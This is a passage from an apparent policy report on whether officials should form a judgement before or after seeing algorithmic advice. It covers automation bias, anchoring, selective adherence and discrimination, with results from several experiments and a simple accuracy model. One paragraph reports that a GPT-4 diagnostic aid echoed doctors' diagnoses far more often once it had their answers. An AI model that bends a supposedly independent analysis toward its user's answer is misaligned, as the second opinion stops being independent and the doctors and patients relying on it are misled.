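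Agudo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for judging first. But Buçinca and colleagues drew their main results from the three forcing designs combined, and found no significant differences between them. The experiment therefore gives an agency no reason to prefer a recorded judgement to a thirty-second delay, though it could easily have missed a modest difference because each participant used only two designs.

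The forcing designs also helped some people more than others. When the advice was wrong, people who enjoy mentally demanding tasks became clearly better at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Other people improved only slightly at this, and that improvement could have been chance. Both groups became better at spotting the right ingredient.

### Changing the machine's answer without correcting it

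Few people in Agudo and colleagues' experiments accepted the machine's wrong ratings, and the order of judgement made no significant difference to how many did. In the third case of the first experiment, 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating, 15 in the machine-first group and 10 in the human-first group. In the second experiment, 24.2 per cent of the machine-first group and 21.1 per cent of the human-first group accepted at least one of the three wrong ratings.

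In the first experiment, 35 of 76 participants in the machine-first group and 32 of 74 in the human-first group chose "medium", which was neither the correct answer nor the AI's wrong rating. These figures are what remains after subtracting the participants who were right and those who copied the AI. The seven witness statements pointed in the opposite direction from the AI's rating, and these participants chose the option in between.

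The usual measures of over-reliance would miss these people, because they did not accept the machine's answer. Yet a compromise can have serious consequences. If a Catalan prisoner's file supports a low rating, but the software shows "high" and the official enters "medium", the log records an override. The official appears to have corrected the machine, even though the prisoner's rating is still worse than it should be.

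Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found another way adjustments go wrong. In an experiment in autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. They could choose a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. One group had to accept the recommendation, and the other could adjust it.

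Being able to adjust the algorithm's recommendations made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm, but their changes lowered accuracy. They were less likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors. When they did change those, they tended to make smaller adjustments, Sele and Chugunova explain in a summary for an Oxford law blog.

The experiment compared people who could adjust with people who could not, so it doesn't show whether forming a view first would have helped. But it weakens the assumption behind machine-first review that an official will notice when a recommendation is badly wrong, since noticing requires some idea of the right answer. Green and Chen tested this more directly by comparing people's reliance on the risk score with its accuracy in each case. People who predicted first relied on it no more when it was accurate than when it wasn't.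 They also judged its overall accuracy poorly, and tended to rate it higher when it had performed worse on the cases they saw.

### Anchoring, searching and workload

Agudo and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the AI's rating. This fits both the gap in initial judgements and the 9 or 10 points in the second experiment. But participants may instead have treated the rating as evidence. They didn't know how the AI had reached it or how often the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, the AI's ratings had agreed with the witnesses twice before contradicting them, so giving the rating some weight was not obviously a mistake.

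The difference matters for choosing an order, because committing to a view first should protect an official from anchoring but not from treating the machine's answer as evidence. The fall from 66.2 to 43.2 per cent in the human-first group is hard to explain by anchoring on the AI alone, since those people had already chosen an answer. Probably people were both anchoring on the AI's answer and treating it as evidence.

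In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 adults in the United States to rate products such as a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product from its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The AI summary had more influence when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People also tended to underestimate how much the summaries affected them, so officials may not reliably know whether a machine has swayed them.

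All of Wang and colleagues' participants recorded a rating based on a seller's description before they saw any summary. That rating didn't remove the advantage of an early summary, but reading the reviews first did reduce the summary's influence. Although shopping for a friend is very different from deciding a benefit claim, the experiment suggests that a provisional judgement protects an official mainly if she has read the evidence before making it. An official who only glances at the baker's application form can still enter "pay" as the first judgement the software requires, without having read the landlord's letter on page 14.

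The second proposed mechanism would also operate there. An official who already has an answer may look for less evidence. Agudo and colleagues' experiments can't test this, because both groups read all the witness statements before the rating appeared. Their results show that early advice can change judgement even when everyone has had the same evidence. If it also leads officials to search less in a real office, the total effect could be larger.

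The experiment with meals comes closer to testing it. To make their AI give a wrong answer, Buçinca and colleagues had it miss the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. For example, its list of ingredients for a plate of rice and chicken might leave out the rice. Participants could see the whole meal, and almost half of those working alone picked the right ingredient. Only 8 per cent did when they were shown the AI's incomplete list and confident suggestion, and 64 per cent of answers followed its wrong choice. The council's system makes the same kind of error when it can't read the scanned letter.

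The experiment recorded participants' choices but not where they looked, so it doesn't establish whether they stopped examining the picture. Some may have noticed the rice and deferred to the AI anyway. A benefits office could investigate this more easily than a laboratory can, by comparing which pages of the file officials open under each order and how long they spend on them.

Workload is the third mechanism, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, working with AI advice, sometimes under time pressure. It reports automation bias in its purest form in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make this bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change. But time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors worse, because performance fell by more than the shortage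 of time alone would explain.

*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* (2026), a study from the International Conference on Machine Learning, combines all three mechanisms in a simulated welfare office. It describes an "optimisation trap", in which early advice, condensed information and a heavy workload gradually weaken officials' review of cases while the officials keep their formal authority. Four open-source language models played the caseworkers, and equations tracked their attention and their trust in the algorithm. The models made 16,070 eligibility decisions in total.

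When the caseworkers saw the recommendation before forming a provisional assessment, they corrected fewer of the algorithm's errors in routine cases, with drops of 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points across the four models. They also depended more on the algorithm in unusual cases when it was more accurate in routine ones, but only if its advice came first. If that happened in a real office, improving the tool could make things worse for applicants it handles badly, such as those with irregular income from gig work.

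The researchers warn that these results come from language models and are not estimates of how people behave. The results also depend partly on the equations they chose for attention and trust. A council therefore can't use the size of the drop to estimate how many errors its staff would miss. Researchers could test the simulation's predictions on real caseworkers, and the one about improving the algorithm should be tested before an agency relies on accuracy gains to justify machine-first review.

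### From volunteers to judges and other professionals

Most of these experiments used online volunteers or students, who had little at stake and no training in the decisions they made. Agudo and colleagues defend the choice by citing earlier research in which laypeople and professionals responded similarly to justice algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, saying that automation bias persists with new AI tools but that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. Public officials differ from online volunteers in all three.

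The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* are the clearest example here of professionals judging before they see advice. They were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether right or wrong, and this was a bigger problem than automation bias. Committing to a view first may therefore protect experts from bad recommendations but also stop them from benefiting from good ones.

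*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) takes a similar approach to compare cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. In each of ten scenarios, participants classify an aircraft, receive a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and then keep or change their answer. This design is suitable for comparing cadets with civilians, or advice from a machine with advice from a person. It can't show the effect of order, because every participant classifies the aircraft before seeing the recommendation.

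Trials with serving judges, such as the Dane County experiment by Ben-Michael and colleagues, have tested whether to show judges a risk score, not when to show it. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a newer randomised trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and the PSA alone. That comparison can help a court decide whether to use the tool, but it doesn't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of its timing.

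Even the effect of showing a score may differ between a trial and ordinary use. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the Dane County judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing half the time. If she followed it only when it appeared in more than 60 per cent of her cases, there would be no effect in a trial that showed it in half of them, but a large effect once the court introduced it in every case.

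Raji and Liu also model two reasons why a judge might follow a tool less over time. She might have a limited capacity to act on high-risk warnings, and so respond to fewer of them as their number grows. Or she might see the tool make mistakes and lose trust in it. These are mathematical models of how judges could behave, not observations. But they suggest that a short trial of either order may be a poor guide to how officials will treat the machine's advice after a year of using it.

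## What is lost when the human commits first?

An official who has already entered an answer may be unwilling to change it. If she keeps a wrong answer when the machine has the right one, the machine's second opinion does not help the claimant. Trained professionals in one experiment kept their answer in almost every disagreement with the machine, but those in another often improved theirs.

### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

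*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with people doing their own kind of work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. An AI tool gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60 per cent or more. Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, the milder form of machine-first review. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, clicked a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then revise their diagnosis.

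The eight who committed first rarely revised their judgements. Between them they assessed 10,560 findings and changed their judgement on 70, or about 5 per cent of the findings on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. They often spent little time looking at its output.

Looking longer would have helped them, because the AI was better than they were on most measures. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 other radiologists who had labelled the same images had marked it. The AI was right on 94 per cent of findings, compared with 91 per cent for the radiologists who saw its output at once and 90 per cent for those who committed first. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, though, because only about 7 per cent of the findings were present, so marking every finding absent would have scored 93 per cent. When the AI marked a finding as present,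 it was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for radiologists who saw its output at once and 39 per cent for those who committed first. The difference between the two groups of radiologists could be chance.

Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the right answer was most reliable. The table shows how often each group was right.

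| | Saw the AI's output at once (11 people) | Committed first (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Committing first seems to have helped the radiologists avoid some of the AI's mistakes, but also made them miss some of its corrections. It appears to have raised their accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 points when the AI was right. If the AI were right on 94 findings out of 100, radiologists who committed first would lose nearly two right answers and save about a quarter of one.

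The sample is too small for very precise estimates. One group had only eight people, so one or two unusually stubborn or able radiologists could have produced these differences. The standard error on the 66 per cent is 4 points, as large as the gap. Before analysing the data, the researchers estimated about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference in how often the groups agreed with the AI. They found a difference of two points, 91 per cent against 89.

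The order made the most difference to less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that was not critical, radiologists who saw the flag at once marked the finding as present in 76 per cent of their answers, compared with 65 per cent for those who committed first. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. Perhaps the radiologists examined critical findings carefully whether or not the screen showed a flag. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs to be tested in a separate study.

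Surprisingly, committing first didn't take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who committed first felt that the AI slowed them down, rating its help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They found it useful for 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. This gap in usefulness was less than 10 percentage points over the first five images and as much as 30 over the last five. Each radiologist saw the images in a different random order, so harder images at the end can't easily explain the change. A benefits office would have to worry that its officials would drift in the same way, entering their own view and then clicking past the algorithm's because it rarely seems worth reading.

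Two other results favour showing the machine's answer early. The radiologists who saw it at once agreed with each other more than those who committed first, scoring 0.55 against 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. An agency that bought its tool to make decisions more consistent would lose some of that benefit if its officials committed first. The radiologists who saw the AI's output at once also seemed more inclined to ask for help when they disagreed with it. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would consult a colleague in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for those who committed first. These rates varied a great deal from person to person, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

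Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the eight radiologists revised so little because reopening a finished diagnosis feels like an interruption. They had to stop, reassess and reaffirm work that seemed complete. Some participants also thought the tool was often wrong. The screen may have discouraged revision too, since the radiologists had to go back through a list of 33 findings to see what the AI had flagged. The official dealing with the baker's claim would see one disagreement, with a reason attached, so she might well be more willing to reconsider. In that case, 5 per cent would be a pessimistic estimate for her office.

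### Doctors who did revise

A newer trial supports the idea that presentation matters. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors in the United States written descriptions of patients and asked for possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI was a version of the language model GPT-4 with special instructions. Twenty-seven doctors saw its analysis before giving theirs. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then gave their answers to the AI. For both groups, the AI produced a table of where it and the doctor agreed or disagreed, with a short criticism of each diagnosis.

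The doctors who committed first scored 75 per cent before they saw the AI's analysis and 82 per cent after. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent. So people who have committed to an answer can still make good use of a second opinion.

The doctors could revise their answers more easily than a benefits official could, because they could add a test or a diagnosis without conceding that the rest was wrong. An official who changes "refuse" to "pay" reverses her whole decision. Sending the disagreement to an adjudicator would spare her from doing so, but it would take more staff time.

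Even here, the AI-first order did slightly better. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent overall, 3 points more than those who committed first. That difference was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from a 2-point disadvantage to an 8-point advantage. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the advantage was 8.9 points and statistically significant. Everett and colleagues regard the trial as exploratory, and it used written cases instead of real patients. Still, like the radiologists' results, it suggests a modest loss from committing first when the tool is good.

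The doctors who answered first also took longer, an average of 688 seconds per case rather than 631. The difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. Together with the radiologists' results, this suggests that the extra time is small, at least when people are doing the whole assessment anyway.

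The AI in the trial also appeared to anchor on the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases that Everett and colleagues checked, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3 per cent of the time when the AI went first, and 48 per cent when it had already received the doctor's answer. A council that used a language model for second opinions could lose much of the benefit in the same way, because a model given the answer "refuse" may be less likely to point out the landlord's letter. To avoid this, the model would have to assess the claim before it received the official's view, even if she saw its assessment afterwards. A fixed formula that takes only the facts of the claim doesn't have this weakness.

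### Police officers, pathologists and cadets

People sometimes resist advice that contradicts their intuition even when they haven't written down an answer first. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, asked 124 Dutch police officers to imagine a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. After each crime, the officers had to choose one of two places to go to help close off the area, and a mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route. The officers trusted and followed its recommendation when it matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendation didn't increase their trust.

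The experiment varied whether the advice fitted the officers' intuition and whether it came with an explanation, so it can't show the effect of timing. But it weakens part of the case against a human-first order. An experienced official may resist a recommendation she finds implausible even if she sees it before judging the case herself. Professionals who reject correct advice after committing to a view would probably reject some of it under machine-first review too.

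The pathologists described in the previous section show how complicated the balance can be. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the level that a common DNA test requires. In the 560 estimates made with the AI, the specialists switched to the AI's side of 25 per cent only 67 times. The switch made their estimate right 29 times and wrong 38 times.

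By that measure, the specialists would have done better to stick a little more firmly to their first estimates. Yet the AI brought their estimates closer to the true percentage on average, even though it led some specialists across the line in the wrong direction. The AI was very accurate on only about half of the images, which may explain why the moves across the line were so often mistakes.

The two-week gap also limits what the study shows about committing first. The specialists were not defending an answer they had just given, and they saw the AI's estimate while making their second. Some of the 67 changes may have happened only because people give slightly different estimates on different days.

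In *What is Human in Judgment?*, 236 cadets and 702 members of the public classified aircraft, committing to an answer immediately before they saw advice. The members of the public came from nine countries, were of similar age and had been to university. When the aircraft were easier and the advice came from an AI, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

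The cadets' training may have made them more careful, but the comparison can't establish that because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still undergoing testing. The public barely responded to this information. Trained officials who know a tool's record might therefore become more willing to revise their judgements when revision is justified, which is encouraging for a human-first order.

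The researchers also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. The true rate at which people who commit first waste good advice is probably much lower than this, because the count seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. Someone who was right from the start, received correct advice and kept her answer would then count as having rejected it. Each cadet classified five easier aircraft, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with advice on these aircraft, which is close to the study's figure of 516.

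### How accurate does the machine have to be?

Whether reluctance to revise does more harm than good depends on how often the machine is right when the official is wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who reviewed default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who did not respond to a claim, with and without an AI assistant. Unaided people did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement they checked. People who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from following its correct recommendations than they lost from following its wrong ones. The better the tool is compared with the staff, the more an agency stands to lose if its officials ignore the tool's corrections.

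A simple model shows the trade-off. It assumes that the decision is yes or no, with one right answer, and that the official's errors are independent of the machine's, so she is as likely to be wrong on a claim the machine gets right as on one it gets wrong. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Share of cases the machine gets right | Varies |
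| *h* | Share the official gets right unaided | 0.70 |
| *o* | Share of her right judgements she abandons for wrong advice | 0.20 |
| *c* | Share of her wrong judgements she corrects after right advice | 0.30 |
| *k* | Share of right advice she keeps in machine-first review | 0.95 |
| *d* | Share of wrong advice she catches in machine-first review | 0.25 |

In a human-first order, the final decision can be right for three reasons. The official and the machine may both be right, the official may be right and resist wrong advice, or she may be wrong and accept right advice. Adding these together gives:

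Human-first accuracy = *ah* + (1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *o*) + *a*(1 − *h*)*c*

In machine-first review, she either keeps right advice or catches wrong advice:

Machine-first accuracy = *ak* + (1 − *a*)*d*

Suppose the machine is right on 600 of 1,000 claims. In a human-first order, the official and the machine are both right on 420 of them. She resists wrong advice on another 224 and corrects herself on 54, which makes 698 right decisions. In machine-first review, she keeps right advice on 570 claims and catches wrong advice on 100, which makes 670, or 28 fewer. If the machine is right on 800 claims instead, the human-first order produces 744 right decisions and machine-first review produces 810, or 66 more.

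| Machine accuracy (*a*) | Human-first accuracy | Machine-first accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.600 |
| 0.6 | 0.698 | 0.670 |
| 0.7 | 0.721 | 0.740 |
| 0.8 | 0.744 | 0.810 |
| 0.9 | 0.767 | 0.880 |

The two orders are equally accurate when the machine is right about 66 per cent of the time. That break-even point depends on two gaps. When the machine is wrong, the human-first order is more accurate by *h*(1 − *o*) − *d*, which is 0.56 − 0.25, or 0.31. When the machine is right, machine-first review is more accurate by *k* − [*h* + (1 − *h*)*c*], which is 0.95 − 0.79, or 0.16. Then:

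Break-even accuracy = gap when the machine is wrong ÷ (gap when it is wrong + gap when it is right)

Here that is 0.31 ÷ 0.47, or 0.66. The radiologists' results on the clearest findings give almost the same value, 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.67. The match is a coincidence, and both of those gaps are uncertain.

The assumed values for *o* and *c* are close to the 0.20 and 0.34 that Berger and colleagues found across their ten datasets. There is much less evidence for *k* and *d*, since researchers usually ask people for a judgement before showing them advice. The break-even point is sensitive to some of these choices:

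| Change to the assumptions | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| The official rarely revises, for better or worse (*o* = 0.05, *c* = 0.05) | 0.64 |
| She accepts right corrections twice as often (*c* = 0.60) | 0.82 |
| She is more accurate unaided (*h* = 0.90) | 0.96 |
| She catches more wrong advice in machine-first review (*d* = 0.47) | 0.36 |

If an official revises her judgements as rarely as the radiologists, the break-even point hardly changes, because she resists bad advice as well as good. But the machine's advice then adds almost nothing to her accuracy, which stays close to 70 per cent however good the machine becomes. With a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, machine-first review would be 17 percentage points more accurate.

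If the official accepts more of the machine's correct advice, the human-first order becomes competitive with a much better machine. Reducing how often she abandons her own right answers helps less. Using the cadets' 8.3 per cent for *o* instead of the public's 18.2 per cent raises the break-even point only from 0.67 to 0.71. Both percentages are rough substitutes for *o*, because the trials behind them probably include some in which the participant's own answer was already wrong.

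The last row shows how much the case for a human-first order depends on people missing errors when they see the machine's advice first. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, when the advice was wrong, people who judged first were only 9 points more accurate than people who saw the advice first. Raising *d* to 0.47 produces the same gap in the model. The human-first order is then better only if the machine is right less than 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question, so no agency should be using such a tool in either order.

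The row for a more accurate official probably makes the human-first order look better than it is. It assumes that an official who is right 90 per cent of the time unaided still catches only a quarter of the machine's mistakes when she sees its answer first. Greater skill should improve *d* as well as *h*.

In some settings both gaps may be small. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on judges and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges mostly decide as they would have without the tool, changing when they see it can't make their decisions much more or less accurate.

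### When errors cluster, or nobody agrees on the answer

The official's and the machine's errors may not be independent, because the two often work from the same file. If a document is missing, both may go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the machine is right on 80 per cent of claims and the official on 70 per cent, as before, but she is right on 80 per cent of the claims the machine gets right and only 30 per cent of those it gets wrong. When the machine is wrong, her final decision in a human-first order is now right only 24 per cent of the time, which is no better than the assumed 25 per cent in machine-first review. The human-first order has lost its advantage on these claims, while machine-first review still does better when the machine is right. Claims that confuse everyone would probably also reduce the share of errors she catches in machine-first review, so an agency would need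 to measure the effect on both orders.

In the baker's claim, by contrast, the official can read the landlord's letter and the council's system can't, so she is likely to be right where the system fails. A human-first order is most valuable when the official and the system have different information or make different kinds of mistake. An agency that compares only their average accuracy would miss this.

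The machine's errors can also cluster in one type of case. A tool might be right on 90 per cent of ordinary claims but only 50 per cent of claims that include scanned letters. If a quarter of claims include them, its average is 80 per cent, well above the model's break-even point. With the original values for the official, machine-first review would be more accurate than human-first review for ordinary claims (0.880 against 0.767) but less accurate for claims with scanned letters (0.600 against 0.675). Choosing machine-first review for every claim because of the tool's average would therefore give a quarter of claimants the less accurate order.

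The model also gives every error equal weight, although in benefits, as in bail, one kind of error may be much worse than the other. One order could produce fewer errors overall but more of the serious kind, so an agency would need to calculate the two kinds separately.

A harder problem is that none of the six quantities has a definite value when there is no agreed right answer. Even the radiologists, looking at the same X-rays, often disagreed. Fogliato and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult images, and agreement among the experts who supplied the right answers was weak, at 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. A radiologist who spotted something that most of those experts had missed would have been marked wrong.

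The council can establish as a fact whether the baker's brother still lives at the address. But whether a prisoner deserves temporary release depends partly on how much risk a community should accept for the sake of his rehabilitation, and two careful officials can disagree about that without either being mistaken. The agency could still measure how often officials agree with each other under each order. If they agree more when they see the machine's recommendation first, as the radiologists did, their decisions are more consistent but not necessarily better.

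## Which order treats people more equally?

Equal treatment means that two people whose cases are alike in every relevant way get the same decision, whatever their sex, ethnicity or nationality. An agency can make its decisions more consistent without making them fairer. If a model scores foreign claimants too harshly, officials who follow it will agree with each other and make the same mistake.

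When the model judges first, its bias can reach every file in the agency, because every official starts from its output. An official who judges first and distrusts people with foreign names enters her answer before anything has challenged it, and she may then be reluctant to change it. Both concerns are reasonable, but we know of no experiment that has compared how the two orders treat different groups. Researchers have mostly studied whether a model's bias affects people's decisions, and whether people follow a machine's advice more readily for some groups than for others.

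### How a fair recommendation can lead to unequal decisions

Selective adherence means following a machine's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype or a view already held. It can lead to unequal decisions even if the machine treats everyone alike. Suppose a council's system recommends refusing 20 of every 100 claims from each of two ethnic groups. Officials override half of these recommendations for group A, which leaves 10 refusals, but only a quarter for group B, which leaves 15. Group B then faces 50 per cent more refusals than group A.

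Selective adherence can also occur when officials judge first. Suppose they wrongly enter "refuse" for 10 of 100 eligible claimants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, and the machine correctly recommends "pay" every time. If officials accept 30 per cent of these corrections in both groups, 7 and 14 wrong refusals remain, so the gap falls from 10 to 7. If they accept half of the corrections for group A but only a tenth for group B, 5 and 18 remain, and the gap grows to 13 even though both groups have fewer wrong refusals than before.

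An algorithm that is fair on its own can become unfair when people follow it selectively. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) shows that it is often impossible to design one that avoids this.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite Albright's research on a Kentucky bail reform that used risk scores to set a recommended default. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention before trial. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues more generally that human discretion can add new bias to decisions instead of removing the algorithm's.

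Child-protection screeners in Allegheny County had the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and others, which compared the screeners' decisions with what the county's algorithm would have produced alone. The gap between Black and white children in the share of reports investigated was 9 per cent with the screeners and would have been 20 per cent with the algorithm alone. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were right, since a county could investigate the same share of each group and still choose the wrong families. Both the Kentucky judges and the Allegheny screeners had an algorithm's output when they decided, so seeing it first doesn't determine whether human discretion widens or narrows a racial gap.

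### Three Dutch experiments and a scandal

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested selective adherence. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told all participants that the scores were 95 per cent accurate, but told some that an algorithm had produced them and others that consultants had.

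The scores and the written evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a positive or mixed evaluation, while a colleague with a higher score had a negative one. Participants who dropped the teacher with the 4 were following the score.

In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5 per cent did so when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9 per cent when it came from consultants, so people were no more likely to defer to the algorithm.

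The second experiment, with 904 members of the public, also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and others saw "El Amrani", which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. The third experiment repeated this with 1,345 civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies. The table shows how often participants of Dutch descent dropped the teacher with the lowest score.

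| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | "El Amrani" |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Overall, 12.3 per cent of participants from the public followed the low score when the teacher was called El Amrani, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch surname. This is the experiments' main evidence for selective adherence, but it is fairly weak because the gap amounts to about a dozen people and is statistically significant only when tested for a difference in the predicted direction alone.

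Most of the gap also came from people who believed consultants had produced the score. Among those who believed an algorithm had produced it, the surname made a difference of only 1 percentage point. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence affects both kinds of advice. That is a fair reading, but the study provides little direct evidence about algorithms.

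The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. They were less likely to drop the low-scoring teacher if she was called El Amrani (5.0 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent otherwise). They were also less likely to follow an algorithm than consultants.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed them in February 2021, just after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had brought down the government. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to flag high-risk claims, and nationality was one of its inputs. Staff then checked the flagged claims by hand. The authorities wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

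Having officials judge first at the checking stage would probably not have been enough to protect these families. As in any triage system, officials knew from the flag that the algorithm had rated a claim as suspicious. To judge independently, they would have needed a mixture of flagged and unflagged claims without knowing which was which.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations for the civil servants' results. Training might have made the civil servants less prejudiced than the public, though other research has found discrimination among professionals too. They might also have given the answers they thought were expected, especially as the survey panel had links to the government. The researchers find it most plausible that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public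 body using an algorithm.

One result partly supports this explanation. The 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms were not significantly more or less likely to follow an algorithm than to follow consultants. This suggests that the scandal made people wary of algorithms, but it doesn't show that the scandal also changed how they treated the teacher called El Amrani. To show that, the researchers would have needed a similar survey from before the scandal.

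### Does a model's bias reach the decision?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The professionals were asked to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

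Some professionals chose without help. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI help, they tended to favour women, but with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias by nationality. This is good evidence for the worry about machine-first review, because the professionals were randomly assigned to an AI and its bias affected their choices despite the warning.

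The experiment also partly supports the worry about the official's own prejudice. Before the professionals saw any applicants, they stated which kinds they preferred. These preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues emphasise that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, but the advice seems to have neither increased nor reduced their personal prejudice.

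Removing gender and nationality from a model, as the researchers did for the fair AI, may not be the best way to make decisions equal. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show mathematically that if the decision-maker is biased, leaving out such information can fail to reduce disparities and can even increase them. In their laboratory experiment, predictions that used gender-specific information reduced the average gender gap in decisions. One possible reason is that people who believe women do worse at a task will mark women down if they think the prediction ignored gender, but have less reason to do so if it already took gender into account.

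How much a model's bias affects the joint decision seems to vary. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington study in which people reviewing job applicants accepted an AI's biases unless they were obvious. But *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) found that some models reduced bias in the joint decision while others passed it on or increased it.

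Experienced staff may also give a score little weight. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Two models of similar accuracy, trained on slightly different years of past applications, each gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, alongside the application. The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants, so chance determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower one.

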